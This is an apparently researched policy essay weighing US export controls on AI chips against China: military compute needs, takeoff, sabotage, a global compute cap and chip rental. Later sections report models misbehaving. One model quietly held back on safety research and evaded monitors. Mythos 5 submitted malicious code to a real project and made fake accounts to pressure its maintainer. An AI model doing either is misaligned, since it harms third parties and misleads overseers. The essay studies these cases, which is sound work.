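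Suppose an intelligence agency wants a model to read ten million intercepted messages a day, each about 500 tokens long. If the model uses 40 billion weights for each token, it does about 80 billion operations per token, so by a rough calculation the agency would need about 15 H100s. If the agency instead has a reasoning model write 5,000 tokens of analysis on every message, it would need nearly 500. Doing the same for a hundred times as much material would take almost 50,000, more than half the capacity of Horinger.

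Attacking computer networks takes little compute per target. AISI estimates that each run of its simulated attack costs $85, so a state could make a million attempts for $85 million. Searching for unknown flaws in software can use far more compute, because there is always more code to examine. Defending a country's own networks can also use far more. A country with seven times the compute could search more code or search the same code more thoroughly, though each additional search would probably find less than the one before.

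Planning takes a lot of compute for a short time. During a crisis, a headquarters might want thousands of AI agents to test its plan against different enemy responses before the next morning. A government could meet this demand in time by taking over data centres that normally serve civilians, if it had made the legal and technical arrangements in advance.

Weapons research may be the military activity that can use the most compute, and the one where a country could benefit most from having much more compute for running AI. AI agents could propose new materials, engine designs or guidance software and test them in simulation. A laboratory with more agents could explore more possibilities at once, and the extra compute can keep adding results for years. But someone still has to build and test the weapon, and that work may limit progress more than the number of AI researchers does.

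China's total compute does not immediately limit most of these tasks. One per cent of ChinaTalk's estimate of that total is 28,000 H100s, nearly sixty times what the agency in the example needs to analyse ten million messages a day. A government that gave its armed forces first claim on chips could supply many such projects, while civilian companies bore most of the shortage. America's compute advantage would affect China's armed forces mainly through research, the search for software flaws and slower growth in the economy that pays for those forces.

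Procurement records suggest that organisations connected to the Chinese armed forces want large chips as well as small ones. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research organisation that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese institutions were buying restricted Nvidia chips through contracts worth millions of dollars. The sellers hid the chips among other goods and used companies without the usual credentials. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. The records don't show how the buyers used the chips.

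Some of these cases involve small quantities. C4ADS also identified 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that traders diverted to China and Hong Kong through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. That sum would buy about 400 H100s at $34,000 each, too few to train a frontier model but almost enough for the intelligence agency in the example. Smuggling on this scale barely changes the national ratio but could still meet the needs of a military laboratory. CNAS (2025) estimated that smuggled chips made up about 6 per cent of the deployment compute China acquired in 2024, though the true figure could have been from 1 to 30 per cent.

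More copies of a worse model also do not always make up for its lower quality. Clancy and Naugle compare AI to air power, in which a small fleet of modern fighters would do well against a larger fleet of much older ones. They would therefore measure a country's AI power by the number of recent frontier models it has as well as by its total compute. The comparison fits cyber operations fairly well, since a thousand copies of a model that cannot find a particular flaw may all miss it. It fits less well when the task is reading millions of messages and both sides' models can do so accurately. If the two sides' models are about seven months apart, each side can probably do most routine military work, and the side with more deployment compute can do more of it. The comparison with fighters would fit better if the gap in quality were much wider.

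## When would a lead in frontier compute be decisive?

The gap in quality could become much wider if AI systems took over AI research. A developer whose systems designed their own successors might turn a lead of a few months into one that no rival could close. People in the field call such rapid progress a *takeoff*, and a lead large enough to prevail over all rivals a *decisive advantage*.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, imagines AI that amounts to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". If it had 100 million members, ten million could work on making drones and another ten million on weapons research. He thinks a country three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He therefore wants democracies to share chips and chipmaking machines with each other and deny them to adversaries. His colleague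 Tarun Chhabra told a US Senate subcommittee much the same (Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so both men have a commercial interest in the policy as well as inside knowledge.

For a lead in compute to become decisive, five things have to happen:

1. More compute gives the leader better models.
2. Those models speed up AI research.
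3. The faster research carries the leader further ahead.
4. The leader turns its models into military power before rivals catch up or attack.
5. The leader uses that power.

If each step had an 80 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones had happened, the whole sequence would have about a one-in-three chance. That would be enough to justify an expensive policy, but it is far from certainty.

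### Does more compute give better models?

Chhabra says that AI developers need energy, talent and compute, and that China meaningfully lags only in compute. By his figures, the best American-designed chips are about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and their makers produce perhaps a hundred times as many. The gap in the compute each country can use is much smaller than this gap in production, at around 6 or 7 to 1, because China also imports, smuggles and rents chips.

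How a developer trains its models can matter as much as how many chips it has. Most training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Better predictions mean a lower "loss". Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss. But they scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, a 22-point gap that equals about a year and a half of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year. Reinforcement learning takes compute too, but a rival that learns such a method can narrow the gap considerably without having as many chips as the leader.

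### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The most direct evidence comes from inside the companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that AI agents working without help completed 46 per cent of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents completed 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for running models.

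Completing tasks is only part of making progress. In a September report, OpenAI calculated that its research staff used 3.1 days of agents' work for every day of human work, but warned that overall progress would probably not speed up by as much. The work that agents do badly takes up more and more of the researchers' time, and experiments still need chips. If agents did half of a project instantly, the project would still take half as long as before.

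METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its previous pace, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check this properly.

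A plausible rival explanation is that each company may have had the same one-off gain at a different time. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, when agents were too weak to have caused it. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist attributes this to a speed-up at OpenAI, which had begun training models to reason, and argues that progress at Anthropic sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. METR accepts that other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, so the disagreement is mainly about what has kept Anthropic's pace high since then.

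Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, measured the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code, unseen in training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

This does not mean that AI's usefulness has grown seven times as quickly. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, so it would have missed nearly all the progress from GPT-4o to o3. OpenAI also admits that the sample of code is small, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The cause of the steep fall in loss is also uncertain. The forum user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then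 fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. If so, the fall should level off once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

#### Choosing the right experiments

Besides writing code, researchers have to decide which experiments are worth running and what the results mean. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models do this on eight AI research problems. The model being tested proposed experiments, and a second model, the same in every test, wrote the code and ran them on a single H100 for up to 40 hours of computing. At least two human experts attempted each problem under the same conditions, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt as the standard.

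The best expert needed 2.3 times as much computing as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same result (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37). Since December 2025, the leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of their final results, however, has doubled every 14.6 months both before and since.

If a rival's models followed the same two trends seven months later, the leader's models would be about five times as efficient with experiments, but their final results would be only 1.4 times as good. If the leader also had seven times the chips, multiplying that by the fivefold efficiency would give a 35-fold advantage in experimental work. That is probably too high, because Jaffe and Sherburn tested experiments run one after another, and they warn that saving time in this way is not the same as having more chips. Their problems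 also gave quick, clear feedback, which a lot of research does not.

### Can the speed-up sustain itself?

A one-time doubling of research speed would help the leader, but a takeoff requires each improvement to bring the next one sooner. Suppose that AI researchers take 12 months to double their own productivity, then eight months to double it again, then a little over five. If that pattern continued, ten doublings would take just under three years. If new ideas became harder to find, so that the doublings took 12, 15 and then 19 months, ten doublings would take 33 years.

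Researchers disagree about which of these is closer to the truth. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, breaks the process into three stages: better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, finds strong new evidence for the first stage and weaker evidence for the other two. Anthropic's progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. But a shortage of compute for experiments could still cap progress at several times today's pace. Some new methods might also work only in training runs larger than any done so far.

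Davidson thinks a self-sustaining takeoff has become more likely but is far from inevitable. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their estimate into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the chance of a takeoff driven only by better choice of experiments rose from 51 to 88 per cent, and the median date for AI far beyond human ability moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call the substitution naive, and it extrapolates from a trend less than a year old.

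A shortage of compute would slow the leader's takeoff, but it would also make the leader's extra chips more valuable, because the side with more chips could run more experiments.

### What a six-month lead is worth

At a steady pace, a developer that is six months ahead has six months of extra progress. Suppose that its models then make its research five times as fast, while its rival continues at the old pace. After six months, the leader has made the equivalent of 30 months of progress at the old pace, and the rival has reached the point where the leader sped up. The leader's advantage after that depends on how much the rival speeds up. The table shows this advantage in months of progress at the old pace.

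| Months since the leader sped up | Nobody speeds up | Rival speeds up fivefold after six months | Rival speeds up twofold after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 18 | 18 |
| 6 | 6 | 30 | 30 |
| 9 | 6 | 30 | 39 |
| 12 | 6 | 30 | 48 |

A rival that speeds up just as much stays six months behind, a gap now equal to 30 months of progress at the old pace. But if the rival has too few chips to run as many AI researchers as the leader, it keeps falling further behind. This is the best argument that the compute ratio matters during a takeoff.

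Amodei assumes a three-year gap in his comparison with swordsmen. China's average lag of seven months would amount to three years of progress at today's pace only if American research ran about five times as fast as now while Chinese research did not speed up. At the twofold pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, it would amount to 14 months. The speedup is also likely to be more gradual than in the table, with the rival already using AI only months behind the leader's, which would keep the gap smaller.

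#### Theft and imitation

A rival could avoid the six-month wait by stealing the leader's model. If it stole the model two months after the leader sped up, it would go from 14 months behind to level with the leader in a day. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that AI companies can keep out the best foreign intelligence services, so such a theft is a realistic possibility.

The thief would still need chips. With a seventh of the leader's compute, it could run only about a seventh as many AI researchers, so the leader would pull ahead again. Each month the thief failed to improve the stolen model, it would fall behind by as much progress as used to take five months. Theft therefore weakens the case for relying on a lead in models, but the compute ratio would matter more after a theft during a takeoff than after one during steady progress.

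The leader could prevent distillation by using its best model only for its own research, but it would give up revenue it needs to pay for chips. Even then, an employee who changed jobs could describe an important idea in an afternoon.

### From better models to military power

Faster research does not by itself speed up anything else. If 30 months of progress arrives in six months, a shipyard still has only six months to use it. If Ding is right that general-purpose technologies take decades to spread, such a short lead would be almost irrelevant.

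Chhabra argues that the frontier matters, but he concedes much of this. He says America could lead in models and still "lose the marathon" if its companies and government are slow to adopt them. He puts China's manufacturing and defence industry at more than twice the size of America's, and its shipbuilding capacity at more than 200 times America's. If advanced AI mainly helps countries build weapons faster, China might gain more from a slightly worse model than America would from a better one. The ten million AI geniuses that Amodei imagines working on drones would still need factories, motors and batteries.

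A lead of months could matter more for weapons that consist mostly of software, because a state could copy them in minutes instead of waiting for a factory to build them. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND consider both slower changes in the balance of power and a possible "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack so effective that its victim could not retaliate in kind. A state launching such an attack would still need to know the enemy's networks well, and some military systems are not connected to the internet.

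#### Nuclear weapons

China and Russia could respond to a disabling cyberattack with nuclear weapons. To protect itself, the leader in compute would have to find their submarines and mobile launchers, interfere with the systems that order a launch, or shoot down the missiles. It would have to succeed almost completely, because a defence that stopped 99 per cent of 300 warheads would still let three through.

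In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei doubts that nuclear deterrence would hold against a country with much better AI, which might find ways to locate submarines or deceive the people who operate nuclear forces. He may be right that such methods exist, but the leading country would have to rely on them without having tested them in a real war, and it could lose several cities if they failed once. A rival that feared such an attack could also build more warheads or put its forces on higher alert, neither of which requires frontier AI.

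A lead in frontier compute can be valuable without overcoming nuclear deterrence. The leader might win a conventional war, steal secrets or put more pressure on its rival in negotiations. These are good reasons to want a lead, but they are ordinary military advantages, and rivals have time to respond to them.

### Sabotage by the side that is behind

A rival that expects to lose may attack before the leader's advantage is complete. Hendrycks and colleagues base a strategy on this, called mutual assured AI malfunction. They argue that if one state tries to dominate through AI, its rivals will fear that it may succeed and leave them at its mercy, or lose control of its AI and endanger everyone. Either way, the rivals have a reason to stop the project. They could spy on it, secretly corrupt its training runs, attack its power and cooling systems, and finally bomb its data centres. Hendrycks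 and colleagues think that great powers can already do these things and that knowing this should discourage all of them from racing. They recommend building data centres far from cities and making clear in advance which actions would bring which response.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND dispute the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). One important difference is that a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, whereas a saboteur has to act first. The saboteur must judge from uncertain evidence that a project is about to become dangerous, and could easily act too late. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster in February 2026, but the company did not publish this until November. A foreign government with no spies in the company would have learned of the change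 nine months after it began, a delay longer than China's average lag.

Sabotage may also only delay a project. Bombs destroy chips, but copies of the weights survive elsewhere, and a takeoff that needs only existing chips could continue in any remaining data centres. Bombing a data centre in Tennessee would also be an act of war against a nuclear power, so a threat to do it may not be credible.

The further chip controls push a rival behind, the more it has to gain from sabotage and the less it has to lose if both sides start destroying data centres. For China, the chip factories in Taiwan are much closer targets than data centres in America. Controls that created a decisive lead might therefore provoke an attack on the supply chain that the lead depends on. This risk makes a very large lead more dangerous to pursue than the table suggests, but it is no reason to give up a modest one.

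### Would the leader use its advantage?

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it from building its own. It had few bombs at first, its people had just fought a long war, and its leaders did not know how soon the Soviet Union would succeed. The leader in AI could be just as unsure how long its lead would last. It would also have to trust its AI systems with a great deal of military power, and it might prefer to use the time its lead gives it to make them safe.

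Companies hold the lead today, so a government would first have to gain control of the best models or persuade their owners to cooperate. Amodei worries that a government or a company might use such AI to seize power at home, and he wants legal checks on both. Abroad, he proposes using the lead to make a coalition of democracies so attractive that other countries join it. That would take years of negotiation, so the lead would have to last far longer than it would for a sudden attack.

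### Which controls each view of takeoff favours

People who expect a fast, self-sustaining takeoff within a few years have the strongest case for strict controls now. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and most chips sold to China today will still be working then. On this view, the United States should immediately restrict large-scale chip sales and rentals, and protect model weights just as carefully, since a single theft could erase the lead. It matters less that controls encourage Huawei to build a rival industry, because the contest may be over before that industry matures.

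If AI speeds up research but compute limits by how much, the whole stock of chips matters over a longer period. Controls should then cover chips that are good for running models as well as chips for training them, because a rival would need chips both to run AI researchers and to carry out their experiments. Restrictions on chipmaking machines become especially important because they limit how many chips a country can make for itself years later.

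Those who, like Ding, expect AI to spread over decades would rather promote adoption at home than make large sacrifices for a few months' delay. They might still restrict chipmaking machines if allies could maintain the policy for long enough, but they would weigh the benefits against lost sales and the growth of Chinese suppliers.

Someone who takes the danger of sabotage seriously would want each side to know roughly what the other is doing. Controls that record where large clusters are would help, as would agreed limits on how fast either side advances. On this view, a secret race for the largest possible lead would be the worst policy, even for the country most likely to win.

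## Does preventing loss of control require a lead, or a limit on everyone?

A country could win the race to build the most advanced AI and then lose control of it. Some people who fear this want cautious developers to be far enough ahead that they can slow down without being overtaken. Others want to stop everyone, including the leader, from building systems that nobody can control.

### The case for a lead

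The largest developers will probably build the first systems able to escape human control, so a government that wants to inspect such systems has only a few companies to watch. In 2026, for example, OpenAI judged that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for hacking. OpenAI concluded that it needed safeguards during development as well as before release, against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model.

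Early inspection matters more for loss of control than for misuse. Toner's answer to misuse relies on the months between an ability's first appearance and its spread, but a system that escaped from its developer would escape before that period began. Toner is also much less confident that society could adapt to loss of control, because people have no experience with machines more capable than themselves.

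Inspectors can watch the leading developers whether or not one of them is far ahead. The argument for a lead is that it gives a country time to make its systems safe, as Amodei said in an interview with ChinaTalk in early 2025. If the United States and China are evenly matched, he said, each has strong economic and military reasons to continue, and nothing prevents either from doing so. He agreed with opponents of American safety laws that if the United States slowed down, China would overtake it. But a country with a two-year lead could spend perhaps six months on safety and still be ahead. It can gain such a lead by speeding up or by holding its rival back. Speeding up leaves less time for caution, so he favoured export controls to hold China back, though he admitted that the plan might be futile.

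The American lead is much shorter than two years. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, so a six-month pause would use up nearly all of the lead. A quarter of the lead, the share in Amodei's example, would be less than two months. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, calls using up a lead in this way "burning a lead". He points out that it provides only as much time as the lead itself, which may be short if everyone is racing.

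If one American company paused alone, another would probably overtake it long before a Chinese company caught up. Amodei responds that one law can bind all the companies in a country, and Carlsmith is also more hopeful about domestic regulation than about international agreements. The United States could therefore use its seven-month lead only if its government made every leading company slow down together.

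### The case for a limit on everyone

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that a lead would not be enough. They define superintelligence as AI that is substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. Nobody can reliably read a model's goals from its weights, and the researchers expect companies to build superintelligence before learning how to give it safe goals. They think it could then take power from humanity permanently and probably cause human extinction.

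If they are right, the danger comes from AI reaching a certain level of capability. A lead would affect who reached that level first, and perhaps how carefully, but everyone would suffer the result. Many experts consider extinction much less likely than Scher and colleagues do. In a 2023 survey that they cite, 38 per cent of researchers at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance would justify a worldwide halt.

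Carlsmith uses a hypothetical example to compare the value of a lead with the value of restraint. In it, the chance of extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if a rival does, and 10 per cent if both go slowly. Winning the race lowers the chance by 10 percentage points compared with losing it, and mutual restraint lowers it by a further 40 points.

With these odds, a country has good reason to rush if it expects its rival to rush, but it may prefer to hold back if it expects its rival to hold back too. Suppose it values survival under its own leadership at 100, survival under its rival's at 30, survival after mutual restraint at 65 (halfway between them), and extinction at 0. The expected value is then 50 for rushing alone, 58.5 for mutual restraint, and 12 for letting the rival win. If the country always valued survival after restraint at the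 halfway point, it would prefer rushing alone to mutual restraint only if it valued survival under its rival at less than about 11, which is not much better than extinction.

Carlsmith compares this to a stag hunt, a game-theory situation where each side wants to cooperate if it expects the other to. It is more hopeful than an ordinary arms race, in which each side does better by building more weapons whatever the other does. But the odds are invented, and a government that did not believe in the danger would rush regardless. Restraint therefore depends on each side convincing the other that it sees the risk, and on each having some way to check what the other is doing.

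### What a worldwide cap would require

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a treaty that drew on the agreements covering nuclear and chemical weapons. Scher and colleagues' draft describes how a cap might work. The United States and China would lead a coalition that aims to include every country. Members would ban training runs larger than 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and could conduct smaller ones freely. Training GPT-4 took about twenty times the proposed maximum, and training DeepSeek's R1 took about four times. People could keep using existing models.

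The coalition would find existing AI chips, track new ones and send inspectors to the data centres that hold them. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, outside a monitored site. At 30 per cent of their rated speed, 16 H100s would finish a 10²² FLOP training run in about 24 days but take more than six years to finish a 10²⁴ FLOP run. Export controls on chips and chipmaking machines would apply mainly to countries that refused to join. Members could impose sanctions on anyone who tried to build superintelligence and, if those failed, disrupt the project.

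Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Without these restrictions, the cap would gradually stop working, because better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability about threefold a year. A model that today takes ten times the maximum compute would fit under the cap in about two years. To keep the same capabilities out of reach, the coalition would have to lower the maximum from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP after a little over four years. It would also have to reduce the 16-chip allowance to one chip after two and a half years, and eventually monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

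Progress can also come suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress. A completely different approach to AI might need far less compute than current methods, and inspectors might have little warning of it.

The research ban would cover work on more capable general AI but allow narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned work. Governments could interview them, encourage whistleblowers and check that approved training runs used only permitted methods. The ban is probably the hardest part of the agreement to enforce, because a researcher can develop an idea without buying any chips. It could also hinder safety research, which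 often needs capable models to study. Carlsmith sees this as one of the main difficulties with pausing AI, along with the danger of concentrating power in whoever enforces the pause.

A pause covering fewer countries would gain less time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the limit elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal would give up the American lead and many of AI's benefits, and that governments do not yet want it.

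The draft has also become harder to carry out since Scher and colleagues published it in November 2025. They wanted to act before anyone trained a model that could automate much of AI research, because people could use such a model to find better algorithms to make up for a shortage of chips. OpenAI's agents already do some AI research unaided. A cap on new training would therefore probably also need limits on the use of existing models, which Scher and colleagues say would be more invasive.

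### A wider gap can come with a higher frontier

Chip controls can widen the American lead while making dangerous AI arrive sooner. Suppose, on an invented scale, that the leader's best model scores 100, the rival's scores 90, and people could not control any model that scores 130 or more. Without controls, both sides improve by 10 points a year. An export ban slows the rival to 6 points a year. If the leader gets the chips the rival would have bought, it speeds up to 12 points a year and reaches 130 in two and a half years instead of three.

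| Policy | Gap after two years | Leader reaches 130 after | Rival reaches 130 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 10 points | 3 years | 4 years |
| Export ban, leader's supply unchanged | 18 points | 3 years | 6.7 years |
| Export ban, leader gets the extra chips | 22 points | 2.5 years | 6.7 years |
| Cap of 110 on both sides | 0 points | Never, while the cap holds | Never, while the cap holds |

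When the leader gets the extra chips, the gap more than doubles, but the danger arrives six months sooner. If the leader stopped just short of 130, it would have more than four years before the rival reached that level, compared with one year without controls. The ban therefore reduces the risk of losing control only if the leader stops in time.

Stopping in time would be difficult because researchers cannot reliably predict when a model will gain a dangerous ability. Scher and colleagues give this as the reason they set their limit low.

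The extra chips in the example are realistic, and CNAS gives them as one reason to oppose exports. That reason makes sense for a government that mainly wants to win, but someone who mainly fears loss of control should ask what the American companies will do with the chips.

### Would a leader slow down?

In his 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that the evidence of danger was nowhere near strong enough to make two competing superpowers pause, and that people who wanted a pause should first produce that evidence. By September 2026 he was himself arguing, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. One of his reasons is how fast AI has advanced since that summer.

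Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes principles for legislation and describes voluntary steps by Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the principles include giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees and setting a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors.

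There is still no clear public example of a leading developer that stopped improving its models for months to work on safety. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026 and at least three newer models by November. Companies have been more willing to restrict access to a finished model, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. Restricting access can reduce misuse, but the company can keep using the model for its own research, so the frontier may advance just as fast.

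Money is one reason for AI companies to keep developing AI. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) writes that Anthropic is winning the commercial race, has had two profitable quarters in a row and is preparing to sell shares to the public. He accepts that competition makes AI more dangerous but does not think the companies should regulate themselves. He notes that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably to Amodei's proposal. Supporting it requires little of them until a law makes them act.

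Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objects that a slowdown would help China. A larger lead would weaken this objection but might not end it, since people who put winning first can always ask for a bigger lead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks why anyone should assume that the United States would control an AI powerful enough to give it overwhelming superiority.

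A government could make the argument for a lead more credible by deciding in advance how it would use the lead. For example, a law could say which test results would require every domestic company to stop training larger models, and for how long. Without such a rule, each company would have to decide for itself whether to pause, at the very time its newest model was most valuable.

The leader would also have to get useful safety research done during the pause, and companies increasingly expect AI to do much of it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed sabotage of safety research in four frontier models. But the later *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed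 this. A six-month pause that relied on such a model might produce much less than six months' worth of safety research.

### Does misbehaviour follow the frontier?

Inspectors could concentrate on the newest models if the most capable ones were always the worst behaved. An accident at AISI provided some evidence on whether they are. In July 2026 the institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left the model's internet access on and switched off its hacking safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) says no real-world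 harm resulted.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) then tested eight models in 100 fully simulated hacking exercises, measuring how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Developer | Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
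| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

The rate rose with each new OpenAI model. Among Anthropic's models, it rose steeply up to Mythos 5 and then fell almost to zero in the three models after it. Capability alone cannot explain both patterns, so differences in training probably matter a lot. But greater capability may make a badly trained model more dangerous. When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 did not attack, the reasons in their written reasoning were mostly practical obstacles. The newer models more often reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task.

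The improvement in Anthropic's models may be smaller than it appears. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its behaviour in only 2 per cent of runs, while the later Anthropic models suspected this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell how much of the fall is due to better behaviour rather than to models recognising the test. Astra's result is also uncertain, because in 89 per cent of runs its reasoning stated that the results it was getting were fabricated. It might behave differently on a real network.

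Other tests gave different results. Anthropic recreated an earlier incident in which Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of the simulated runs. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, which almost never attacked in AISI's exercises, did so in about 30 per cent. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions, although AISI found that Astra attacked more often. A government should not treat one low score as proof that a model is safe.

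A model that understands its situation better does not necessarily behave better either. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the July incident in a simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information to Mythos 5's notes showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16, the model usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person, but it attacked in every run. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

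These incidents fall well short of a loss of control. Anthropic investigated four of them itself and found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks, worked together or tried to evade oversight. But its pre-release tests had not revealed how severe the problem was. One kind of monitor would have missed Mythos 5's attack on the software library, because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. Anthropic cites the difficulty of such testing as one reason to slow frontier AI development.

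All eight models in AISI's comparison came from two American companies, so it doesn't show how well other developers' models behave. Open-weight models usually lag by four to eight months, so they should match Mythos 5's hacking ability between October 2026 and February 2027. Their developers may not have repeated whatever training made later Claude models attack less, and people can run the models on their own machines without any monitoring. Inspecting the largest companies can catch a reckless model when it first appears, but within a year the same problem may appear in models that those inspectors never see.

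## Should a country be able to rent chips it may not buy?

AI developers often train and run their models in data centres that belong to other companies. The customer sends code and data over a network and downloads the results, which can include the weights of a finished model. Until November 2026, this *remote access* let Chinese companies legally use chips that Nvidia was not allowed to sell them. ChinaTalk estimates that chips rented abroad supply more than a third of the compute available to Chinese companies.

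Renting was legal because American export controls covered things that crossed a border. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, advised that they did not apply to supplying computing power over a network. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed this in 2014, which was before large language models existed.

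In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, Tan (2026) notes that some military uses, such as autonomous weapons and split-second battlefield decisions, still require physical possession of the chips. Rented chips are good enough for training frontier models, analysing intelligence and most commercial work.

### What the owner of the chips can see and stop

A company that sells a chip usually learns little about what the buyer does with it, but a company that rents one out has to measure how much the customer uses it to send a bill. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that billing records and basic data about the hardware would probably let a provider tell whether a customer is doing a large training run or running a finished model. The provider could also work out how much compute each customer had used. They compare providers to banks,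 which check their customers' identities and keep records to help governments stop money laundering.

Providers cannot currently check what data a customer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test without reading the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will eventually let customers prove these facts without revealing anything else.

A provider might also lie to protect a valuable customer, so researchers are looking for evidence that an outsider could collect. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) measured the electricity used by a single Nvidia H200. Five-second recordings were enough to tell, with 97 per cent accuracy, whether the chip was training a model, running one or doing unrelated work.

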